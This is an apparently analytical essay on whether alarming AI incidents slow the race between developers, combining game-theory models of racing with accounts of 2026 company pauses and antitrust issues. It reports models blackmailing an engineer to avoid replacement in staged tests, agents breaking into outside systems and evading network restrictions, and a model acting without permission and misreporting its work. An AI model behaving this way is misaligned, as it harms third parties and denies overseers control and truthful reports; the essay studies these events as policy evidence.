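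Laboratory tests in 2025 produced behaviour that researchers had feared for years. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 emails from a fictional company showing that an engineer who was about to replace the model was having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to expose the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and models from every developer resorted to blackmail, at rates of up to 96%. Researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other ways out, so these figures don't predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The press covered the results widely, but no government ordered a developer to act on them.

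Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, describe humanity's reaction to warning signs from AI as "a collective shrug". In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models later did both, but only some of the time and in contrived tests, so observers could always find a reassuring explanation, and developers have an incentive to find one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that by the time a model tries harder to escape, people will already be used to hearing about such attempts.

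Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a real disaster might not help either, because a superintelligence trying to kill people would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any AI disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a weaker system and suggest a different remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, developers might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Their main precedent is COVID-19. Scientists disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but even the possibility seemed a strong reason to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

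Their argument accounts better for governments ignoring the blackmail tests than for how governments treat AI failures in general. California passed SB 243 two months after they wrote, and Australia's plan covers serious risks from frontier models as well as data breaches. Still, neither response would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which is their concern.

### Do warnings need preparation?

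Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks warnings fail when the public isn't ready to interpret them. She gives three conditions for one that works:

- it provides evidence that people already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action
- people can recognise this quickly
- it points to an appropriate next step

Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals report the deaths one by one and blame them on things like power cuts and faulty software updates. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. ChatGPT was an effective warning for Elmore herself because she had already thought about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation.

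The blackmail tests fit her account well. Most people had no settled view beforehand of what a model's behaviour in a staged test would mean, and experts disagreed about it afterwards. Bing's chatbot easily met the second condition but arguably failed the other two. The Italian order fits poorly, because the Garante could use privacy law to issue an order to a company over a data leak without deciding whether AI was dangerous.

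Her conditions are probably more useful as advice to campaigners than as a theory of regulation. They are also hard to test, because whenever an event has no effect, one can say the public wasn't prepared. Measuring what people believed before an event would help, but nobody seems to have done this for these cases.

Some other campaigners think governments will act without a disaster. They argue that politicians could usually wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting because their own lives weren't at risk, but an AI that could kill everyone would threaten them too. Once politicians understand this, the campaigners expect them to treat AI like a possible war with a powerful enemy. Governments recognized the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

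The nuclear example also counts against the argument. The two governments understood the danger, failed to agree on terms, and built tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who fear for their lives may decide it is safest to get the weapon before their enemy does. Accepting an argument is also different from feeling threatened by it. Coxon's warning alarmed senators on the left and the right, but the bill from Sanders and Casar has not become law.

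### Victims, culprits and narrow rules

Governments seem to act quickly and narrowly when they can identify a victim and a culprit, and to do little about diffuse dangers. The Cruise crash and the Grok images fit this pattern well, as does the lack of any response to the blackmail tests, in which the only victim was fictional.

The other cases fit less well. Italy responded faster than in any other case with a known event except the Grok images, although the leak's victims were mostly anonymous and had lost little. The teenage suicides involved named victims and companies, but a new law took a year from the first lawsuit. Australia's breach had a known culprit but no identifiable victim, and the proposed rules are broad and have been slow to develop. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit worst, since both require frontier developers to prepare for catastrophes that have not happened.

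Existing legal powers explain the speed of the responses better than the victims do. The Garante and the DMV could each issue an order without asking a legislature, and Britain could bring into force an offence that Parliament had already approved. California had to pass a bill to regulate companion chatbots, and Australia still has to pass one for frontier models. These powers also help explain why the quick responses were narrow, since a motor vehicle agency can take a company's cars off the road but can't set rules for AI in general.

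Officials may also punish concealment more readily than danger. Cruise left the dragging out of its account, OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the breach, and the Garante's later case against OpenAI included an alleged failure to report the 2023 leak. By contrast, Sydney's misbehavior was visible to its users, and Anthropic published the blackmail results itself. But officials may have left those two cases alone because they did little or no harm, and concealment doesn't explain the response to Grok, which produced its images in full public view.

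Seven episodes are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since five of them are well known partly because governments responded. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, has well over a thousand entries. Many have an identifiable victim and a known company, and most led to no new rule. An identifiable victim may make government action more likely but isn't enough to cause it.

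## What does a warning do to a race, in theory?

An alarming event can change how AI developers behave before any government makes a rule. Each developer may revise how dangerous it thinks the technology is and what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has several models of a race between developers, and their predictions differ on whether a warning slows the race. Much of the difference comes from how much danger a developer's own haste adds in each model, and whether its rivals would slow down if it slowed down.

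### Why teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model that many later modeling papers cite. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

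A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and capabilities range evenly from 0 to μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But each of the n teams would win 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The teams reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone, when the benefit equals the cost:

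s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and e are both 1, each team in a two-team race chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race probably won't win unless it skimps on safety, so it has less to lose by doing so.

Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the danger. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

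Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues' definition of enmity (e) implies that a warning should help, though they don't discuss warnings. Suppose a team values its own win at 100, a rival's win at 0 and a disaster at −100. A rival's win is then halfway between the best and worst outcomes, so e is 0.5. If a warning convinces the team that a disaster would be worth −400, e falls to 0.2. With five teams and μ = 1, safety rises from 0.4 to 1. But an incident can also reveal how capable a company's unreleased models are, as OpenAI's incident did in July 2026, and that kind of knowledge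 can make a race more dangerous.

### When the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, considers two players who must decide when to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human cognitive task. Whoever releases it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. V is the value of the technology, π is the chance that it is safe, I is the cost of the investment, D is the harm a disaster does to each player, and S is the follower's share of the prize. Their payoffs are:

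Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, because a disaster would hurt the follower as much as the leader. A player deciding whether to lead or follow can therefore ignore it. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

In an invented example, the follower gets nothing, π is 0.8 and I is 8, so leading beats following once V exceeds 10. But V has to reach 35 if D is 100, or 110 if D is 400, before the leader can expect to come out ahead. Between 10 and this higher threshold is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players release the AI although they expect to lose by doing so. A more frightening warning makes this region bigger without changing what anyone does.

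Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back, so the prospect of a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's race, holding back gives no protection because the rival releases its AI anyway.

A warning can even speed up the race if each player believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D × (own π − rival's π), so it grows with D. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as executives who have justified competing in roughly this way. Tan concludes that a warning shot will matter only if it is severe enough to lead to measures that change the payoffs, such as liability or a rule for sharing the prize.

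The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. Tan treats this as the default once a race has begun, which may be realistic but does not follow from the algebra. If neither player releases the AI, each gets 0, which is better than the loss both expect in the suicide region, so a player confident that its rival would wait should wait too.

The prospects for restraint are better in models that start before anyone has committed to racing. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) found that restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that accounting for cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

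### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only as an illustration. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is 90%. Racing therefore raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.4 whatever its rival does. It also adds 0.08 to the chance of a disaster that costs each developer L. (For simplicity, a disaster doesn't cancel the prize.) The net gain from racing is:

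0.4 × 100 − 0.08 × L = 40 − 0.08L

| Believed loss L | Each developer's payoff if both are careful | Payoff to a lone racer | Payoff to its careful rival | Each developer's payoff if both race | Net gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 82 | 2 | 34 | 32 |
| 400 | 50 | 58 | −22 | −14 | 8 |
| 600 | 50 | 42 | −38 | −46 | −8 |

A warning that raises the believed loss from 100 to 400 does not change either developer's choice, because each still does better by racing. Both would be far better off if both were careful, so they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Raising the believed loss above 500 ends the dilemma, because each developer then does better by being careful.

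A penalty F on racing lowers that threshold, because the net gain from racing becomes 40 − 0.08L − F. To stop a developer from racing, F must exceed 32 when L is 100, but only 8 when L is 400. The warning that raised L from 100 to 400 therefore cut the necessary penalty by three-quarters, even though it changed no choice by itself.

The 0.08 that racing adds to the chance of disaster matters as much as the believed loss, L. If racing adds 0.2 instead, a believed loss above 200 is enough to stop a developer from racing. Tan's result is that no loss is large enough to stop a developer that thinks its rival would cause the disaster anyway, because its own racing then adds nothing to the danger.

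Now suppose each developer thinks that a rival's victory is more likely than its own to end in disaster, by a margin d. Racing moves 0.4 of the chance of winning from the rival to itself, so by its own reckoning it prevents some danger as well as adding some. The net gain becomes:

40 + 0.4dL − 0.08L

When d exceeds 0.2, a more frightening warning makes racing more attractive. At d = 0.3, the net gain from racing rises from 44 to 56 as L goes from 100 to 400. Even a margin of d = 0.1 doubles the loss needed to stop a developer, from 500 to 1,000. Two developers can each believe they have such a margin over the other, but at least one must be wrong. Coxon gave much the same explanation for why Anthropic's staff were racing.

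An alarming event can change d as well as L, so its effect depends on who is to blame. News that one company's agents have escaped gives its rivals a reason to trust it less, and so to race harder. If a company's own researchers warn that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence, that should lower the company's opinion of itself.

The event may also raise the prize. If an AI system proves a famous conjecture and both developers conclude that winning is worth 150, racing gains them 60 − 0.08L before any adjustment for d. The threshold for L then rises from 500 to 750. A demonstration of capability is therefore less likely to slow a race than a failure that reveals the same amount of danger.

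### When rivals can see each other slow down

Developers in the example choose once and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety. Here a higher believed risk favours *pacing*, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up:

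- at low risk, the firms race and can't sustain permanent pacing
- at intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium
- at high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not

The boundaries are hazard rates of (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A warning that raises the believed hazard rate from 0.4 to 0.6 then makes pacing possible, and one that raises it above 1 rules out unrestrained racing.

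Fear restrains firms more effectively here than in Tan's model because a firm that slows down can get its rival to slow down too. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each knows that the other also wants to avoid one. At intermediate risk, though, a warning makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that expect each other to race will still race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the international race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival won't, whereas in a trust dilemma that certainty would be enough to make it stop. A warning that changes the payoffs too little to stop a race in a prisoner's dilemma might still stop one in a trust dilemma, if it persuades each side that the other is now ready to stop.

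*Racing to Ruin*, another paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is about trust. In the paper's model, each firm decides when to stop development for good, then keeps earning money from what it has already built. If firms can immediately see when another stops, a higher risk makes them stop sooner. In one of the paper's examples, doubling the initial hazard rate from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the furthest point the technology can reach.

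This depends on firms finding out quickly that a rival has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be dangerous, but the teams in their model learn about each other's strength and cannot respond to each other's conduct. A company may take more risks if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it has less reason to if it can see the rival slowing down. An incident report can contain both kinds of information, so it could make a race more or less dangerous.

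Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition adds to the danger. In Gan's model, three labs pass through a dangerous period that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took both figures as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4%.

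In Gan's model, labs go so fast for two reasons. Each counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, or 65% when averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. When the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%, the figures are 69% and 44%. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down by itself, its rivals slow down too, but by less. A warning that persuades a single company to slow down would therefore do much less than a rule that binds them all.

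### Developers who imitate success

Evolutionary game theory assumes that developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 players who race in pairs. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe players advance s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

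In a short race for a huge prize, everyone does better if all players are safe, provided p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only when p exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe player also beats any safe player it meets. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

When the risk is below 33%, acting unsafely is better for everyone, and a rule against it does harm. Above 78%, players come to act safely without a rule. Regulation helps only between these levels, where players would all be better off acting safely but drift towards acting unsafely. An increase in the risk from 40% to 70% doesn't change which behaviour prevails, much as in the worked example.

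Safe players usually do better in a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the final prize. Warning developers that superintelligence is dangerous and imminent may raise their estimate of the risk, but it also makes the race look short, and short races favour unsafe players.

Later, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) studied how penalties and rewards could improve safety, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) dropped the assumption that all developers are equally well connected. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe developer can reduce welfare in some short races, because it also suppresses beneficial innovation. So a government that reacts to a warning with blanket penalties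 could do harm if the risk is low.

These models have no obvious place for a warning. Players copy successful strategies, so a frightening announcement has no effect until it changes someone's payoff. Real executives can anticipate a disaster, but an experiment with people suggests they may respond more to their rivals than to the size of the risk.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe moves equally often. Across 338 participants, people were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, and those who had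 fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

Fear may still matter, because the experiment put the risk on the individual player rather than on everyone. The findings about rivals also came from unplanned exploratory analyses, but they suggest that a warning could work mainly by getting one developer to slow down visibly. Simulations with language models may be a poor substitute for more such experiments, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models play the same game with more extreme strategies than people do.

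### What happens when the assumptions change

Most of these models give the winner everything or nearly everything. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people and AI systems affect each other, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) object that several AI developers may coexist, with different specialities and prices. If the loser in the worked example still gets 40, winning is worth only 60 more than losing. The net gain from racing becomes 24 − 0.08L, so a believed loss L above 300 is enough to stop the racing.

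Tan's suicide region also disappears if the players share enough of the prize. With the invented numbers above, the follower would need about 42% of it when D is 100 and 48% when D is 400. A warning therefore raises the share the follower needs, and companies would have to agree to that share before they knew who would win.

Repeated play changes the result even more. Suppose the two developers in the worked example meet repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other races, after which both race in every round. At L = 100, a developer that breaks the truce gains 32 at once and loses 16 in every later round, so the truce holds only if developers value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. At L = 400, a developer that breaks it gains 8 and loses 64 in every later round, so the threshold falls to one-ninth. A warning too weak to change any choice in a single race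 could therefore make a lasting truce much easier to keep.

A truce requires later rounds, and a developer that expects the first superintelligence to settle everything doesn't expect any. It also requires each side to notice when the other races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms can hide their most capable models for a while, pacing at intermediate risk can survive only if those models are revealed soon enough. A truce is therefore most fragile when companies do their most advanced work in private.

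The models also mostly leave out customers, staff and investors, any of whom could impose the penalty F without a government. At L = 400, F would have to exceed 8, or 8% of the prize, to deter racing. But these groups can punish only the racing they notice, and if they notice it one time in five, the penalty each time has to exceed 40. If they notice mainly because a company reports its own failures, punishing the company gives it a reason to stop reporting them.

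The public might also be angry at the whole industry. A developer that expects to lose customers whether or not it was careful has no new reason to be careful, though it has a reason to want its rivals restrained. Investors could even make F negative by treating a frightening demonstration as proof that a company is ahead.

The review by Han and colleagues lists as an open question for modelling how public scandals and highly publicised failures change developers' incentives. To answer it, a model would have to let a single event change the loss developers fear, the prize, trust between rivals and the penalty for recklessness, because these changes can push developers in opposite directions. It would also need evidence from real companies about how large each change is.

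## How have rival developers responded to alarm?

Game theory suggests that a developer is more likely to slow down if it can see its rivals doing the same. Between July and December 2026, the leading AI companies admitted to break-ins by their own models, delayed some training, held back a model they had planned to release, and called publicly for slower development. They also kept releasing stronger models, and Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. The companies said that most of the delays lasted weeks and that each company set its own terms.

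### One disclosure led to others

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all of the company's hacking tests on the first day of the search. By the second day, they had found three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

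Anthropic published its findings on July 30. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so without the review these incidents might never have been discovered. All three incidents happened during tests that involved Irregular, an outside contractor. A misunderstanding left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it.

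On August 6, Meta admitted to an incident of its own. Irregular had again left a test connected to the internet by mistake, and Meta's model had exploited a security flaw. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, notes that Meta confirmed this only after a news site reported it, and a day after launching a coding agent, so its admission is weaker evidence of a new attitude than Anthropic's.

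OpenAI's report probably made it harder for its rivals to keep quiet. The second company to confess is less embarrassed than the first, and a company that says nothing risks worse press if a journalist or a victim finds out. Anthropic also publicly encouraged other developers to check their tests.

### What the companies delayed

Developers train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from huge amounts of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks by trial and error and gets rewards for success. A company can pause one stage, or part of one, while everything else continues, so the word "pause" in a headline can mean very different things.

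OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

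A second halt came after an agent in training got around its network restrictions on September 20. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff were to pause a run within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless they could show it was a false alarm. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use by its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

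On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Dropping the release is stronger evidence of restraint than a training pause, because OpenAI could have been selling the model. But OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so it lost only weeks of sales.

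In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic says it paused some reinforcement learning practice tasks for several weeks because they carried higher risks. It also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which is broader than Anthropic's own account. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Summing up the two companies' measures, Axios notes in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that neither is stopping.

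Some of Anthropic's restraint came before the alarm, so it can't have been a response to it. In April, the company gave Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, only to a small group of partners. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes reports that outsiders got access within days. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month so that staff could repair them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features.

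Anthropic's longest delay was to the pretraining of its next model, which it put off by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay.

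Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The aim is to take a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If a company finished such a model every ten weeks, the rule would add at most two weeks, or 20%, to each cycle, and less if researchers kept working with the previous model while they waited.

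| Announced or reported (2026) | Company | What it delayed or held back | Still in force at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Wide release of Mythos Preview | Yes |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | No |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Yes |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Partly |
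| September 25 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most powerful models | Yes |
| September 28 | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Yes |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | Yes |

The last column matters because a company can match a rival's pause only if it knows about it. Most of the reinforcement learning that the two companies paused in the summer had resumed by the time they told the public. Both were reacting to their own accidents, and unless they had told each other privately, neither could have paused because the other did. But Anthropic's pretraining delay still had at least a month to run when Amodei announced it, which gave OpenAI and Google a chance to slow down too.

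### The calls to slow down together

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not say that anyone should slow down yet. In the text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the employees give as a reason that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

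By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier companies, according to Willison (2026). Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone gives up its place to a rival, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position. That explains why no company stopped altogether, but not why they had monitored their own tests so poorly, a problem each could have fixed alone while giving up much less.

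Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses in August. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter, but hoped that next time companies would act before anything went wrong. OpenAI didn't mention the letter when it explained its pause, and the incidents alone would probably have been enough to make companies pause.

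On September 12, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face incident did little damage partly because their abilities were limited, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers. Amodei sees unreleased models, but he offers no calculation to support this forecast.

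He also explains why he did not support a slowdown in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. Models were then too weak to show researchers much about how a dangerous system might behave. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive people and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk.

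The plan in the essay has three parts. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first part. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

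According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support soon afterwards. They did not all support the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Companies could then keep racing in private, where Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest a truce is hardest to keep.

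Altman's promise is the clearest case of one company's voluntary step leading a rival to do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

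The evaluators may also have less access than the companies promised. Mowshowitz, who writes online as thezvi, credits both companies for giving evaluators access, but says it is less than an employee would have. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and annoying to provide.

### A standards body and limits on capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, The Straits Times reported. The companies plan to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight. They went ahead without it and hope to launch by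 the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The three companies that announced the plan are modeling the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, which gets its authority from the law. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI company could refuse to join the new body, or leave when a standard became inconvenient. Meta and xAI are not among the three companies, so even a strict standard might not bind every frontier developer.

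Pachocki has proposed industry-wide limits on capabilities, which would go further than common standards. Such a limit would do more to slow a race than a testing standard, because it would give companies less reason to hurry. A company that meets a testing standard can still train its next model as fast as its computers allow. But a limit is harder to define, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. They would need to agree on something they can measure beforehand, such as computing power, or test models during training and stop when one reaches the limit.

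### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic violation. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, despite its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement between AI companies to train smaller models could face the same objection, since customers would get weaker products than under competition.

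Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, rejected the idea.

On September 18, six days after the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements are usually weak evidence of a conspiracy, because competitors may lawfully make similar decisions if each decides for itself. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from replying to one another's proposals, even though such replies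 would build trust between rivals.

According to game theory, a promise to slow down only if a rival does, verified by inspections, is the arrangement most likely to stop a race, but under competition law it also looks most like a cartel. A delay that one company chooses alone carries the least legal risk but does the least to restrain rivals. Opening a company to evaluators falls in between, because each company can do so independently and its rivals would still learn something about its conduct from the findings.

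Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share information about incidents and testing methods. It would be less useful for an agreement on the speed of development, because a regulator's assurance that it won't sue does not stop customers from suing. A law that set a common limit would largely avoid this risk, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

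### Competition continued

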